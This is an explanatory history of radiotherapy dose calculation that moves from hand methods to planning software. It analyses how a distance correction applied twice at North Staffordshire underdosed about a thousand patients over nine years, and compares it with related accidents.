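# The loss of independent hand calculations as radiotherapy planning became computerized

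## How was a radiation dose worked out by hand, and how did computers take over?

Radiotherapy is the treatment of disease, mostly cancer, with ionizing radiation. Most patients receive it from a machine outside the body, today usually a linear accelerator, which aims beams of high-energy X-rays at the tumor. In brachytherapy, staff place small radioactive sources inside the body or against it. Either way, someone must first calculate how much radiation the machine or sources should give off for the tumor to receive the right dose. Until the mid-1950s, people did this by hand, using printed tables and charts. Computers then took over the work in stages over about four decades, and hand calculation became a way to check their results. Some departments kept this check and others dropped it.

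Absorbed dose is measured in gray (Gy), and one gray is one joule of energy per kilogram of tissue. A centigray (cGy) is a hundredth of a gray and equals one rad, the unit used in older papers. Oncologists, the doctors in charge of the treatment, prescribe in gray and usually split the total into daily portions called fractions. The Scottish Government's *Unintended overexposure of a patient during radiotherapy treatment*, an investigation of a 2015 accident in Edinburgh, gives the example of 30 Gy prescribed in ten fractions of 3 Gy, one each weekday for two weeks.

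X-rays damage healthy tissue as well as tumor, so an overdose can injure the patient, while an underdose can leave the cancer alive. For some tumors, the dose that cures is close to the dose that injures. *Dosimetric Intercomparison at the Scandinavian Radiation Therapy Centres*, by Johansson, Mattsson and Svensson, cites clinical studies in which a few percent more dose could drastically improve the chance of controlling a tumor, and others in which a slightly lower dose to normal tissue prevented severe reactions. An arithmetic error of 20 or 30 percent is therefore a serious accident, and nobody in the treatment room can see or feel it while the beam is on.

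Several professions share the work. The oncologist decides what to treat and with what dose. Medical physicists measure the machines and are responsible for the data used in every calculation. A dosimetrist, or in some hospitals a physicist or a specially trained radiographer, draws up the plan, and radiographers (radiation therapists in the United States) position the patient and deliver the dose. This division of work has changed over time. *The Organization of Clinical Dosimetry. II*, Cohen's 1966 review from the International Atomic Energy Agency, advised that after two or three years in post a physicist should spend no more than a fifth of the working week on routine planning and leave the rest to a trained technician or junior doctors. The jobs overlapped more in Houston in the 1950s, where Marilyn Stovall of the M. D. Anderson Hospital calibrated machines, planned treatments and checked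 doses with a measuring chamber in the beam, according to Aronowitz and Rivard's *The evolution of computerized treatment planning for brachytherapy* (2014).

### From prescription to machine setting

A linear accelerator has a radiation monitor in the path of its beam. The monitor counts in monitor units (MU), and the machine switches itself off when the count reaches the number that the radiographer has set. For a simple treatment that number is the whole point of the calculation. (Older machines with a radioactive cobalt source ran for a set time instead, and the arithmetic was much the same.)

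Physicists calibrate each machine by measuring how much dose one monitor unit gives under reference conditions. On the Edinburgh machine, one monitor unit gave 0.983 cGy at the patient's skin when the skin was 100 cm from the source. A real treatment differs from the reference conditions in several ways, and each difference has its own correction factor.

Depth usually affects the dose most. Tissue absorbs the beam, so a tumor receives less than the layers above it. The percentage depth dose is the dose at a given depth as a percentage of the maximum dose, which a high-energy beam delivers just under the skin. Planners look it up in a table, which in the Edinburgh case gave 82.6 percent at a depth of 5.5 cm.

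The next step corrects for distance, because a beam spreads out as it travels and weakens with the square of the distance from its source. The distance from the source to the patient's skin is called the source-skin distance, or focus-skin distance in some British reports. If the skin is at 110 cm on a machine calibrated for 100 cm, the dose there is (100/110)², or about 0.83, times the calibrated value. This multiplier is called the inverse-square correction.

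Some treatments also use a metal wedge in the beam, thick at one edge and thin at the other, to tilt the pattern of dose across the body. The metal absorbs part of the radiation, and the wedge factor is the fraction that gets through along the middle of the beam.

With these pieces the standard formula for one beam is short:

MU = D ÷ (O × P × W × I)

D is the dose that the beam must give to the tumor in one fraction, in cGy. O is the machine's output in cGy per monitor unit under reference conditions. P is the percentage depth dose written as a decimal, W is the wedge factor (1 if there is no wedge), and I is the inverse-square correction (1 if the skin is at the reference distance). Departments multiply in other factors in the same way, such as corrections for beam size or for a tray that holds lead blocks. *Treatment Time / MU calculation in RT* (Malisan, 2019), a set of lectures for trainee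 physicists, describes the general method as a reference dose multiplied by a correction for each change in the set-up.

The Scottish Government's investigators worked through a simple case in which an oncologist prescribes 20 Gy in five fractions, from a single beam, to a tumor 10 cm below the skin. At that depth 70 percent of the dose remains, so the dose near the skin must total 20 ÷ 0.7, or 28.6 Gy, which is 5.71 Gy on each of the five days. To get the machine setting, the planner converts 5.71 Gy to 571 cGy and divides by the output. At the Edinburgh figure of 0.983 cGy per monitor unit (MU), the setting is 581 MU. The formula gives the same result in one line, starting from the prescribed daily dose of 400 cGy: 400 ÷ (0.983 × 0.70 × 1 × 1) = 581. A wedge that let through 60 percent of the beam would raise the setting to 969 MU.

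The example assumes that the skin is 100 cm from the source. Many treatments use several beams from different directions, and staff must move the patient between beams to keep this source-skin distance. Isocentric treatment avoids this by placing the tumor at the point around which the machine rotates, usually 100 cm from the source, so the patient can stay in one position. For a tumor 10 cm deep, the skin is then only 90 cm from the source, the beam is stronger where it enters, and the inverse-square correction is (100/90)², or 1.23. The setting drops from 581 MU to about 470, or slightly more once the planner allows for a small change in the percentage depth dose at the shorter distance. From 1982 to 1991, staff at the North Staffordshire Royal Infirmary in England made this correction by hand although their planning computer had already made it, and about a thousand patients received too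 little radiation as a result.

When two beams enter from opposite sides, each supplies half the dose. The Edinburgh department's written procedure had planners double the percentage for one beam and divide the prescribed dose by the result. For a body 20 cm thick, one beam delivered 64.8 percent at the center and two delivered 129.6 percent, so a prescription of 20 Gy required 15.43 Gy from each side. A planner who forgot to double would give twice the intended dose.

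The arithmetic in these steps is no harder than multiplication or division. The difficult part is choosing the right table and knowing which effects its numbers already include.

### Charts laid over a body outline

The formula gives the dose at one point. Most of the labor went into working out how the dose spread through the rest of the body.

Planners worked out the dose by hand using isodose charts. An isodose curve joins points of equal dose, as a contour line joins points of equal height. The lecture slides *Isodose distributions* define a chart as a family of these curves for one beam, at equal steps of percentage depth dose. Malisan dates this kind of planning to the 1940s, when advances in measurement let each clinic chart its own beams. A planner drew the outline of the patient's body at the level of the tumor, marked the tumor, and laid the first beam's chart over the drawing,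 then the second beam's, and so on. Where the 60 percent curve of one beam crossed the 40 percent curve of another, the sum was 100 percent. The planner noted the sums at many such crossings and joined equal sums into new curves, which showed the combined dose. If the region of high dose missed part of the tumor or ran across the spinal cord, the planner moved a beam and added everything up again. *1950s radiotherapy physics*, a short history from the British Institute of Radiology, calls the work "a long and laborious process".

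Calculating doses by hand was slow enough to limit what patients could get. Cohen pointed out that a "human computer", a person doing the sums, could hardly produce charts fast enough for anyone to compare several plans for one patient. Cohen suggested several shortcuts. A department could keep finished plans for common arrangements, such as two slanting wedged beams for a tumor near the surface, where the patient's size makes little difference. About half of all patients might be treatable this way, which would free time for individual calculations for the others. Atlases offered finished charts for idealized oval bodies. A planner could spread 20 charts on a table and choose by eye, but 200 would need a system of classification. Cohen also described a quick sketch that kept only the 90, 80 and 50 percent curves, which a planner could draw from the places where the beams overlapped.

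For many patients, hand planning meant picking a chart rather than calculating the dose from first principles. The charts also described a simplified body, since clinics measured their beams in tanks of water. Cohen named the difference between a patient and a tank as one of the two problems the field still had to solve. Cohen advised new departments to use water-tank doses for their first two or three years, with only simple corrections for lung and slanting skin.

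Brachytherapy shows how rough hand methods could be. At Memorial Hospital in New York in the 1950s and 1960s, according to Aronowitz and Rivard, the decision to implant radioactive seeds often came during surgery. The proper procedure was to measure the tumor in three dimensions, compute its volume, read off the dose that volume could tolerate, look up the amount of radium needed, convert radium to radon, and divide by the strength of one seed. This took too long with the patient's chest or abdomen open, so the staff began averaging the three dimensions and multiplying by ten instead. Large tumors often received too low a dose, and at first nobody noticed, because nobody calculated the dose after the implant. Calculating the dose at more than a few points by hand was too tedious when an implant could contain over fifty seeds.

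Hand calculations were simple enough for a second person to repeat, but a history of their loss should not assume that they were accurate.

### From punch cards to CT scans

In August 1955, Kia-Chi Tsien, also at Memorial Hospital, published the first method for automating the chart work, using accounting machines. Nelson (1972), in *Computerized Treatment Planning and Inhomogeneities*, credits the backing of "Mr Watson of IBM" for the experiment, which ran in 1954. Tsien stored the depth-dose data of every treatment machine in the hospital on punch cards, sorted by field size and distance. An operator fed in the cards for the chosen beams. The machine then added the beams' contributions and plotted the isodose lines against the outline of the body. According to Aronowitz and Rivard, this was four times as fast as working by hand, so a dosimetrist could compare several plans in the time one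 had taken before.

At one hospital, a machine now added the charts together. Staff still measured the beams, drew the patient, chose the fields and judged the result. The plot showed only the pattern of the dose, so someone also had to use the formula to turn the prescription into a setting for the treatment machine.

Digital computers followed within a few years, and implants were among their earliest uses because hand methods were weakest for implants. In 1958, Nelson and Mary Lou Meurk developed a program at Memorial that printed doses at points one centimeter apart on a grid, and staff drew the isodose lines through the numbers by hand. In Houston, Stovall learned programming at night school and had a program ready in 1960. The only usable computer at M. D. Anderson belonged to the business office, which needed it for billing during the day, so Stovall put a cot in the office and ran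 patients' doses overnight. Each slice of the body took an hour, and a whole implant took ten. As at Memorial, people drew the isodose lines by hand.

Few hospitals had a computer, so from 1967 Memorial ran a shared calculation service over the telephone network. A hospital sent in the strengths and positions of its sources, a large time-shared machine calculated the doses, and the results came back on a teletypewriter. Six institutions took part at first, and by 1972 more than 60 did. Their staff still collected the geometry of each patient and typed it in, but a computer in another building now did the calculations, using a program the staff had not written.

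Some departments computerized the charts but still planned treatments by hand. Kalnes and Munk's *Automatic Production of Isodose Curves* describes a system at the hospital in Odense, Denmark, that measured the beam of a new accelerator, stored the readings on punched paper tape, and plotted isodose curves and depth-dose tables. Automatic treatment planning had to wait for a larger computer, so in the meantime the Odense planners combined the charts and looked up values in the tables themselves.

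*Treatment Planning and the Development of Modern External Beam Radiotherapy*, an online history by Bortfeld and Orton, dates the first commercial planning system, the RAD 8, to 1968. A rival, the PC-12, came out of work at Washington University in St. Louis. Both were small enough for a single department. The user of a PC-12 traced the patient's outline with a mechanical arm, and the computer stored its programs and data on cards with magnetic strips. Such systems became widely available in the 1970s. They worked in two dimensions, on one slice of the body. Early versions automated the calculations planners had done with charts and a pencil, and a person with the same tables could still follow them.

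That stopped being true once programs began to account for structures inside the patient. Nelson showed a plan for esophageal cancer, with the beam rotating fully around the patient, in which the computer allowed for 15 separate areas that differed from water: lungs, ribs, a vertebra and parts of the treatment table. Nelson judged it unrealistic to expect anyone to do this by hand. For a patient with cervical cancer, a planner using only the body outline had found a uniform dose. But the table's steel structure alone changed the dose pattern so much that 40 Gy to the center of the pelvis would have meant about 47 Gy to the bladder and rectum. Nelson's colleagues did not fully trust either method, and they put measuring chambers into body cavities to test doses they had calculated by computer or by hand.

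Several physicists wrote three-dimensional planning programs in the 1960s and early 1970s, before there were anatomical images detailed enough to use in them. Computed tomography (CT), which Godfrey Hounsfield introduced in 1972, supplied cross-sections of the patient, and over the next decade many hospitals wrote their own planning systems around it. The practice spread unevenly. The British Institute of Radiology's *1980s radiotherapy* highlights a Manchester group that in 1983 was reading source positions from CT images and overlaying isodose curves on the scans.

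The method of calculation also changed. Early planning systems used the same chain of factors as a person working from tables. Malisan explains that later ones use a physical model of the beam, which physicists fit to measurements during commissioning, when they measure, enter and test the system's data before any patient is treated. The software then calculates both the dose throughout the body and the monitor units, so the computer took over the last step of the hand method. People still had to supply correct measurements, outline the tumor and the organs, choose the beams and decide whether the plan was acceptable.

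From the late 1980s, computers also began to take over the choice of beams. In conventional planning, a person sets the beams and the computer calculates the dose. In inverse planning, which Anders Brahme's group in Stockholm developed, the planner specifies the desired dose and the computer searches for the beams that come closest to delivering it. The result is intensity-modulated radiotherapy (IMRT), first given to a patient in Houston in 1994. Each IMRT beam consists of many small, differently weighted parts, too many to calculate by hand in routine work.

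### The same sum as source and as check

Hand calculations have been used both to determine a dose and to check one that a person or program has already worked out another way. The two uses are easy to confuse because the arithmetic is the same.

Staff had to calculate the machine setting by hand for every patient, because no treatment could be given without it, and this kept them in practice. Planning systems ended this for nearly all treatments, but hand calculation survives in simple cases. At Edinburgh in 2015, radiographers still calculated a two-beam neck treatment by hand and used a program to check the result, the reverse of the usual order.

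A hand calculation can be much cruder than the computer calculation it checks. It treats the patient as a flat slab of water and gives the dose at a single point, usually near the middle of the tumor. Malisan cites a comparison of monitor units from a modern planning system with hand calculations from lookup tables for nearly 13,500 treatment beams. The planning system's figures were higher by 1 percent on average for simple arrangements and by up to 3 percent for complicated ones. Because the two methods normally agree this closely, a hand calculation will expose a gross error, such as a missing wedge factor or a wrong distance, but it doesn't give the dose to the spinal cord ten centimeters away.

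Malisan recommends verifying every monitor-unit setting with a second, independent calculation, preferably one with its own beam data and algorithm, and resolving any difference beyond a set tolerance before the patient is treated. The 1997 European directive that Malisan quotes requires member states to ensure quality assurance programs, including quality control and assessments of patient dose, but the quoted articles do not mention hand calculation. A linear accelerator will run on the planning system's number whether or not anyone has repeated the calculation. A department that skips the check saves the planner time that day and, if the number was right, sees no loss.

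## What went wrong at North Staffordshire, and why did it last nine years?

Until 1982, the radiotherapy department of the North Staffordshire Royal Infirmary in Stoke-on-Trent, England, calculated doses by hand. The fullest account of what happened next is *Accident prevention through treatment planning*, a page of case histories from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that does not name the hospital. Staff treated most patients with the skin at the standard 100 cm from the source, where the calculation needs no correction for distance. They rarely gave isocentric treatments, in which the tumor is at 100 cm and the skin is closer, because the doses were cumbersome to calculate by hand.

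Some patients still needed a different distance. For them the technologists, who turned prescriptions into machine settings, calculated an inverse-square correction from the actual source-skin distance. Nobody had written this procedure down. *Major accidents in radiotherapy related to treatment planning*, a set of slides from a 2009 training course, illustrates the calculation for a skin distance of 90 cm. The formula adds 1.5 cm to both 100 cm and 90 cm, because the beam in the example reaches its maximum dose 1.5 cm under the skin, and gives (101.5/91.5)², or 1.23. The simpler (100/90)² gives the same result. The technologists had to divide the setting by 1.23 to avoid an overdose at that distance.

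The department bought a planning computer in 1981 and, after some preliminary testing, began using it for patients in the autumn of 1982. The computer made isocentric plans much less work, and the department began treating more patients that way. When the first of these plans was ready, the technologists assumed that it needed the usual distance correction because the skin was not at 100 cm, and a hospital physicist approved. But the program had already made this correction properly. The technologists divided by the factor a second time, which made the setting too low, and continued to do so for the next nine years.

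Tsien's punch-card machine had left people to calculate the setting, and a department used to hand work could easily have assumed that its first computer left the distance correction to them too.

Sir Liam Donaldson, then England's Chief Medical Officer, gave a slightly different origin for the belief. His annual report, as quoted in Digital Health's *CMO flags up issues with computerised radiotherapy* (2007), says staff "were informed that the computer did not make a necessary adjustment". The two accounts are consistent if what the staff were told was the physicist's approval. Either way, the department relied on someone's word about what the program did. It could have tested the program simply by planning one isocentric treatment on the computer, working out the same treatment by hand from the tables, and comparing the two settings.

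Such testing is part of commissioning. *Towards Safer Radiotherapy*, a report by the Royal College of Radiologists and other British professional bodies, summarizes the accident as "Centre B" and lists the lack of full commissioning before first use as one of the contributory factors. Public Health England's *Safer radiotherapy* also cites a lack of procedures for accepting a new planning system.

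### How much dose the patients lost

The single-beam example from the first section, with 4 Gy a day to a tumor 10 cm deep, shows the size of the error. The correct isocentric setting is about 470 MU, which already includes one division by 1.23. Dividing again gives about 381 MU. The patient then receives 3.24 Gy a day, or 16.2 Gy over five days instead of 20.

The same reasoning works at any depth. If the tumor lies d centimeters below the skin and 100 cm from the source, the correct inverse-square factor is

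I = (100 ÷ (100 − d))²

The correct setting already includes one division by I, and a second correction divides it by I again. Dose rises and falls in step with monitor units, so the patient receives only 1/I of the prescription:

fraction of dose delivered = ((100 − d) ÷ 100)²

| Depth of tumor | Skin distance | Dose delivered | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 95 cm | 90% | 10% |
| 10 cm | 90 cm | 81% | 19% |
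| 15 cm | 85 cm | 72% | 28% |
| 20 cm | 80 cm | 64% | 36% |

This simplified illustration uses one beam and ignores small changes in the other factors, but it comes close to the real figures. The IAEA gives the shortfalls as 5 to 35 percent. By the formula, a 35 percent shortfall corresponds to a tumor a little over 19 cm deep, which is plausible for a beam entering a large adult's pelvis from the side.

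Many of these patients had only part of their treatment isocentrically, which could explain the 5 percent losses at the low end. Someone with a tumor 10 cm deep who received a quarter of the dose that way would lose a quarter of 19 percent, or about 5 percent overall. In a fully isocentric treatment, a 5 percent loss would mean a tumor only 2.5 cm deep, and few people would choose an isocentric technique for that.

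With several beams, the loss differed from beam to beam. For example, a plan might use one beam from the front, passing through 10 cm of tissue, and one from each side, passing through 18 cm. If each is meant to supply a third of the dose, the front beam delivers 81 percent of its share and the side beams 67 percent, so the tumor gets 72 percent of the prescribed dose. Because the beams fall short by different amounts, the isodose curves in the patient's file also do not match the pattern of dose the patient received.

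The IAEA extends the error to all patients treated at non-standard distances, including those who were not isocentric. But when the skin is more than 100 cm away, the beam is weaker, so staff must raise the setting rather than lower it. Correcting twice for a distance of 120 cm would have given those patients a dose 44 percent too high, and none of the accounts mentions an overdose. The Independent's *Physicist in cancer error is reinstated* (1992) described isocentric patients as the only ones affected, which fits the arithmetic better.

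### Why nobody noticed

About 6 percent of the patients the department treated between 1982 and 1991 were treated isocentrically. If that figure and the later count of 1,045 patients are both right, the department treated some 17,000 people and underdosed about two new patients a week. The other patients got the correct dose from the same two linear accelerators.

This meant that the usual physics checks could not catch the error. A health minister told Parliament that monthly checks of a machine's output were normal practice in National Health Service hospitals (Hansard, 1988). The Stoke accelerators could pass every such check because each monitor unit delivered the correct dose, but the treatment sheets specified too few monitor units.

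The patients' symptoms could not reveal the error either. An overdose causes inflamed skin, diarrhea or worse, often within weeks. An experienced oncologist who sees patients every week can detect an overdose of as little as 10 percent, according to Ortiz, Andreo and colleagues in *Prevention of Accidental Exposures to Patients Undergoing Radiation Therapy*, teaching slides from the International Commission on Radiological Protection. Underdoses are hard to discover, so they may continue long enough to affect many people. A patient who has received too little radiation may seem to be tolerating the treatment well. The tumor may grow back months or years later, but some tumors also grow back after a full dose, and a doctor cannot tell from one recurrence whether an underdose was the cause.

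The department's history probably made this worse. It had given few isocentric treatments before 1982, so its doctors had little experience of how such patients react to the right dose. If reactions were mild after 1982, the doctors could have credited the new technique.

The underdosing in Stoke lasted nine years, but an overdosing error of similar size in Exeter was found after five months. On 12 February 1988, staff at the Royal Devon and Exeter hospital installed a new cobalt source in a treatment machine and calibrated it wrongly, so that it gave 25 percent too much radiation. According to the minister's statement in Hansard, staff drew attention to side effects in a small number of patients on 12 July, and a check of the machine found the error immediately. By then it had affected 153 patients on the first count and 207 on a later one.

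The comparison is imperfect because the Exeter error affected everyone treated on the machine, which makes a pattern easier to see, and measuring the beam was enough to find the cause. Visible injuries did not guarantee a quick discovery either. According to one member of Parliament, staff had told a constituent that this treatment never burned anyone. The constituent was burned during treatment in May, badly enough to go into hospital, and nobody followed it up. It is also unclear who found the error. *Radiotherapy dosimetry audit* (Clark, Aird and colleagues, 2015), a review of British dose audits, credits a visiting auditor with discovering what is evidently the same calibration error. The staff's observation and the auditor's measurement may both have played a part.

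*News and Events* describes two more recent underdoses that also lasted for years. At a hospital in Ottawa, wrong output tables led staff to underdose 620 patients between November 2004 and November 2007, by up to 17 percent in those whom doctors hoped to cure. In Australia, a wrong measurement entered into a planning system lowered doses by up to 5 percent from July 2004 until July 2006.

With no symptoms or machine fault to reveal the error, someone would have had to question the procedure, which was hard to do at Stoke. Ortiz and colleagues observe that because the distance correction was unwritten, nobody revised it when the planning system arrived. Anyone writing it down in 1982 would have had to state which numbers came from the computer and what those numbers already included. Instead, technologists presumably passed the rule on by word of mouth, with the physicist's approval.

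A second technologist repeating the sum from the same plan and rule would also have divided by 1.23 and confirmed the wrong answer. This is a common-cause error, which affects both a calculation and its check because both depend on the same thing, here a belief about the software. Only a check that did not depend on that belief could have exposed the error, such as calculating the setting from the prescription without using the plan, or measuring the dose in a water tank set up like an isocentric patient.

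Measuring the dose on patients would also have revealed the error. In this method, called in vivo dosimetry, staff place a small detector on or in the patient during treatment, and a dose 19 or 28 percent too low would have stood out at the first session. Donaldson recommended it in the annual report that Digital Health covered in 2007 and noted that British hospitals still did not commonly use it.

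An outside audit came close to finding the error. In the late 1980s, physicists organized Britain's first national comparison of radiotherapy doses, visiting all sixty-odd centers with a test object and measuring equipment. According to Clark and colleagues, the draft protocol had each center plan and deliver a multi-beam treatment twice, once isocentrically and once at a fixed skin distance. But the project relied on volunteers and borrowed equipment, and each visit was short, so the organizers let each center test whichever technique it used most. Clark and colleagues write that with enough money to test both, the audit might have found a serious planning-system error some years before it came to light. They do not name the hospital, but the description fits Stoke, where 94 percent of patients had other techniques and the department would naturally have tested one of those.

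Government oversight was limited and focused mainly on other problems. The Department of Health's radiation inspectorate dated only from 1989 and had four officials with warrants, according to a written answer of March 1992 in Hansard (1992). It was concentrating on incidents that hospitals had reported, and this approach could not find an error that a hospital didn't know it was making. The department's wider initiatives aimed at reducing doses from diagnostic X-rays. When asked how many patients had suffered from too much radiotherapy and how many from too little, the minister replied that the information for an estimate was not available centrally.

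After the Exeter accident, many radiotherapists wondered whether a systematic underdose might be happening somewhere, according to *Radiation dose error undetected for 10 years* (British Medical Journal, 1992). When the Exeter accident happened, the underdosing in Stoke had already been going on for more than five years.

### Discovery and disclosure

In 1991 the department installed a new planning system, and staff found that its plans disagreed with those from the old one. They investigated and learned that the old program had been correcting for distance all along. The Independent reported that the physicist who made the mistake in 1982 also found it, in December 1991.

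It is unclear from the accounts exactly which numbers disagreed. The old program was right, so its output should have matched the new one's fairly closely. The difference presumably appeared in the final settings, after staff had added their correction to the old plans. If so, comparing the two systems revealed a mistake that staff had made by hand after the old computer's calculation.

The new system exposed the error, though nobody had bought it as a check. It came without the old routine, so staff had to work out again how to get from a plan to a setting. If they had carried the old correction over to the new computer without thinking, as they had in 1982, the underdosing could have continued. Donaldson's complaint that hospitals often discover radiotherapy errors by chance applies here.

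The hospital made the error public in February 1992, about two months after its discovery, when two of its cancer consultants wrote to the surviving patients. After an earlier error at Exeter, where patients waited more than ten days to be notified and many learned of the problem from television, a minister had told Parliament that notifying patients should be a top priority. On 6 February, a local member of Parliament submitted a motion expressing concern about North Staffordshire, which 36 members eventually signed. UK Parliament's *Cancer Treatment In North Staffs* (1992) put the number of patients still living at 447 and the number who had died at 500. It called for an inquiry into whether other health authorities with similar equipment had experienced comparable problems.

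By mid-March three investigations were under way, according to another written answer in Hansard (1992). Under the 1988 radiation regulations, a government inspector was examining the circumstances. The regional health authority had announced an independent inquiry under Sir Peter Baldwin into how the error happened. The local authority had asked two outside cancer specialists, David Ash of Cookridge Hospital in Leeds and Thelma Bates of St Thomas' Hospital in London, to review every patient's case.

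The Baldwin inquiry had reported by September 1992. It singled out the physicist for an "error of professional judgement" and made 11 recommendations, most of which the hospital said it had already introduced. The physicist returned to work. James Evans, the solicitor leading the claims against the health authority, told The Independent that the inquiry had paid too little attention to the delay in finding the error, how it was discovered and how it arose.

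Evans represented people seeking damages and had reason to press for more, but the point about the delay is fair. The physicist's decision explains why the first isocentric patient received too little radiation. To explain why the thousandth did, one also has to ask why nothing else, inside or outside the department, tested that decision in nine years. *Towards Safer Radiotherapy*, a later report by the Royal College of Radiologists and its partners, lists understaffing, a lack of training in new ways of working, unclear protocols, and unclear management and responsibilities, as well as incomplete commissioning.

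The case prompted an independent review body to call for a review of working practices in radiotherapy departments throughout Britain, according to *Call for radiotherapy review in UK*, an April 1994 report by Ceefax, the BBC's teletext news service.

### What harm did the error do?

Ash and Bates published their findings in September 1993. They had reviewed 1,045 cases and concluded that an "adverse effect was possible" in 492 of them, according to an Associated Press report in the Roanoke Times, *Computer error blamed for cancer deaths* (1993). Of those 492 patients, 401 had died, and the cancer had returned in all 91 survivors. Ash and Bates wrote that nobody could tell how many of the deaths the low doses had caused.

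The figure of 401 is therefore the number of deaths among patients whom the reviewers thought the error might have harmed. It is neither the number of deaths the error caused nor the total among underdosed patients, which The Independent had put at 598 a year earlier. The error may have killed many of the 401 or comparatively few. Estimating how many would require the recurrence rate among patients with the same cancers at the same stages who had received the full dose. Even a good estimate could not show which patients the full dose would have saved.

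Later accounts are less careful. The IAEA reports that 492 patients developed local recurrences "that could be attributed to the error", and *Major accidents in radiotherapy related to treatment planning* uses the same words. This is still defensible, since "could" leaves the matter open. The slides by Ortiz and colleagues describe the 492 recurrences as "probably due to the underexposure", a stronger claim made without new evidence. All three sets of teaching material aim to persuade staff to test their planning systems, and the stronger wording suits that purpose, but the reviewers' own conclusion is the one to rely on.

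The uncertainty also mattered in the legal dispute, where the hospital admitted a fault but disputed that it had caused harm. The claims took five years to settle. The Independent's *pounds 2m for victims of cancer blunder* reported an agreement to pay 95 patients and relatives a total of £2 million plus costs. That averages about £21,000 each.

### Where the accounts conflict

Anyone who looks up this accident will find several versions of its basic facts.

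| Account | Patients | Shortfall | Where the second correction came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Independent, 1992 | 989 | 30% for some | "programmed" into the computer |
| Roanoke Times, 1993 | 1,045 | up to 35% | errors in a computer program |
| The Independent, on the settlement | 1,075 | not given | a machine "set up wrongly" |
| IAEA | 1,045 | 5–35% | technologists, by hand |
| Ortiz and colleagues | 1,045 | up to 30% | technologists, by hand |
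| Royal College of Radiologists | 1,094 | 20–30% | wrong correction factors |
| Digital Health, 2007 | 1,000 | not given | staff, by hand |
| *Safer radiotherapy* | 1,045 | 5–30% | reapplied "within a new planning system" |

The patient count probably rose from 989 to 1,045 as the search through nine years of records went on. The best figure available is 1,045, which Ash and Bates used in the title of their 1994 *Clinical Oncology* paper. The origins of 1,075 and 1,094 are unclear. Accounts also differ on whether the error lasted eight, nine or ten years. It ran from the autumn of 1982 to December 1991, a little over nine years.

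The disagreement over the source of the second correction matters more, because it decides whether the error was the computer's or a human's. The newspapers mostly blamed the computer, while the specialist accounts suggest human error. *Accident prevention in radiotherapy*, a journal article, describes the people calculating treatment times as applying the extra factor manually. Several of these specialist accounts draw on the paper by Ash and Bates, so they are not independent. Still, even the newspaper *The Independent* explained that the physicist had not realized the computer already allowed for distance, which makes sense only if the software's correction was the legitimate one and staff added the other.

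Donaldson's report contains a different slip. It says the underdosing affected every cancer patient treated on the machine, which would be many times the true number.

### Was this a loss of skill?

The error began with the first isocentric plan, in the autumn of 1982, when the technologists kept making a correction that the software had taken over. The correction was arithmetically sound, and they had been making it for years. The dates don't support blaming deskilling, because the technologists had been calculating doses by hand until that season and had no time to forget how.

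Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, does not describe the case either. The staff thought the computer did less than it actually did. If they had simply copied its setting onto the treatment sheet, the patients would have received the right dose.

The staff lacked knowledge of the program. The department had used its tables for years and knew which effects their numbers already included. To find out what the planning system's numbers included, the staff needed a manual, the supplier or a test. Even if this knowledge counts as a skill that the department lost when it began using a program written by others, the loss came from a lack of training and testing, and more practice with the old tables would not have prevented it. Other departments have since made double corrections too, with different factors and software.

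Deskilling is a more plausible explanation for the later years, though no account of the accident offers evidence for it. By 1991 some of the staff may have learned the work entirely on the computer, and people who had never calculated a whole isocentric treatment by hand would have had little sense of what the setting ought to be. *Towards Safer Radiotherapy* warns in general terms that heavy reliance on automated systems tends to impair expertise that people no longer exercise, but it does not list this among the causes at Centre B. The department had also done few isocentric calculations before 1982 because they were so cumbersome, which means its staff had little fluency to lose.

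They had the tables, the formula and the ability they needed to do an independent check. For the patient in the example, a person who ignored the plan and calculated from the prescription would have got about 470 MU, compared with 381 on the treatment sheet.

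## Why do corrections get applied twice when calculations move into software?

Any department that moves part of a calculation into software can make the same mistake as North Staffordshire.

Planning software applies some of the factors in a machine setting and leaves the rest to the staff. If staff wrongly believe that the program omits a factor, they apply it a second time, while the opposite mistake leaves the factor out entirely. They can rarely tell from the printout which factors are included, because 347 MU looks the same whether or not it allows for a wedge.

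People working entirely by hand also forget factors. The Royal College of Radiologists traces the Exeter overdoses of 1988 to a factor that someone left out when calculating the output of the new cobalt source. But a hand calculation shows each factor on the page, so a second person can see what is missing. Once a program does part of the calculation, the second person also has to know what the program does.

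### A chain of three factors

Suppose a planner wants to give 200 cGy from one beam, on a machine that delivers 1 cGy per monitor unit under reference conditions. Three factors apply in this invented case: 0.80 for the tissue above the tumor, 0.60 for a wedge, and 1.20 because the patient is closer to the source than the reference distance. The correct setting is:

200 ÷ (0.80 × 0.60 × 1.20) = 347 MU

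The table shows what happens if the staff get two of the factors right and apply the other one twice or not at all.

| Factor | Setting if applied twice | Dose error | Setting if left out | Dose error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, 0.80 | 434 MU | 25% too high | 278 MU | 20% too low |
| Wedge, 0.60 | 579 MU | 67% too high | 208 MU | 40% too low |
| Distance, 1.20 | 289 MU | 17% too low | 417 MU | 20% too high |

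Applying a factor F twice multiplies the dose by 1/F, and leaving it out multiplies the dose by F. A second wedge correction causes an overdose because the wedge factor is below 1. A second distance correction causes an underdose if the patient is closer than the reference distance, as at North Staffordshire, because the factor is then above 1. The error grows as the factor moves further from 1. For a plastic tray that absorbs 3 percent of the beam, applying the factor twice or omitting it would change the dose by only about 3 percent, which few checks would detect.

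Two mistakes can also nearly cancel each other. If the staff in this example left out both the depth factor and the distance factor, they would set 333 MU and deliver 96 percent of the right dose. A test on that one patient would suggest that the calculation was correct, but the error would be larger for a patient with a deeper tumor.

Either the software or the staff can apply each correction factor, so there are eight ways to split three factors between them and 1,024 ways to split ten. Staff have to know which factors their own system applies.

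### Two mistakes with wedges

The IAEA's collection of radiotherapy accidents includes two cases in which a physicist was wrong about which corrections the planning computer made. In Event 23, the computer already included the wedge factor in its calculations, but a physicist said it did not, so staff corrected for the wedge again by hand. Three patients received overdoses of 11 to 14 percent.

These overdoses are much smaller than the 67 percent in the table. A wedged beam alone would produce them only if the wedge were very thin and let through 88 to 90 percent of the radiation. More likely, wedged beams supplied only part of each patient's dose. With a wedge that lets through 60 percent, beams meant to supply between a sixth and a fifth of the total dose would produce these overdoses.

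In Event 31, a physicist handled the wedge factor at a second hospital out of habit, the same way as at the first. Both hospitals had the same planning software, but the second had set it up differently, so the usual method was wrong there. Someone used to adding the factor by hand can apply it twice on a system that already includes it, and someone used to leaving it to the computer can omit it on a system that doesn't.

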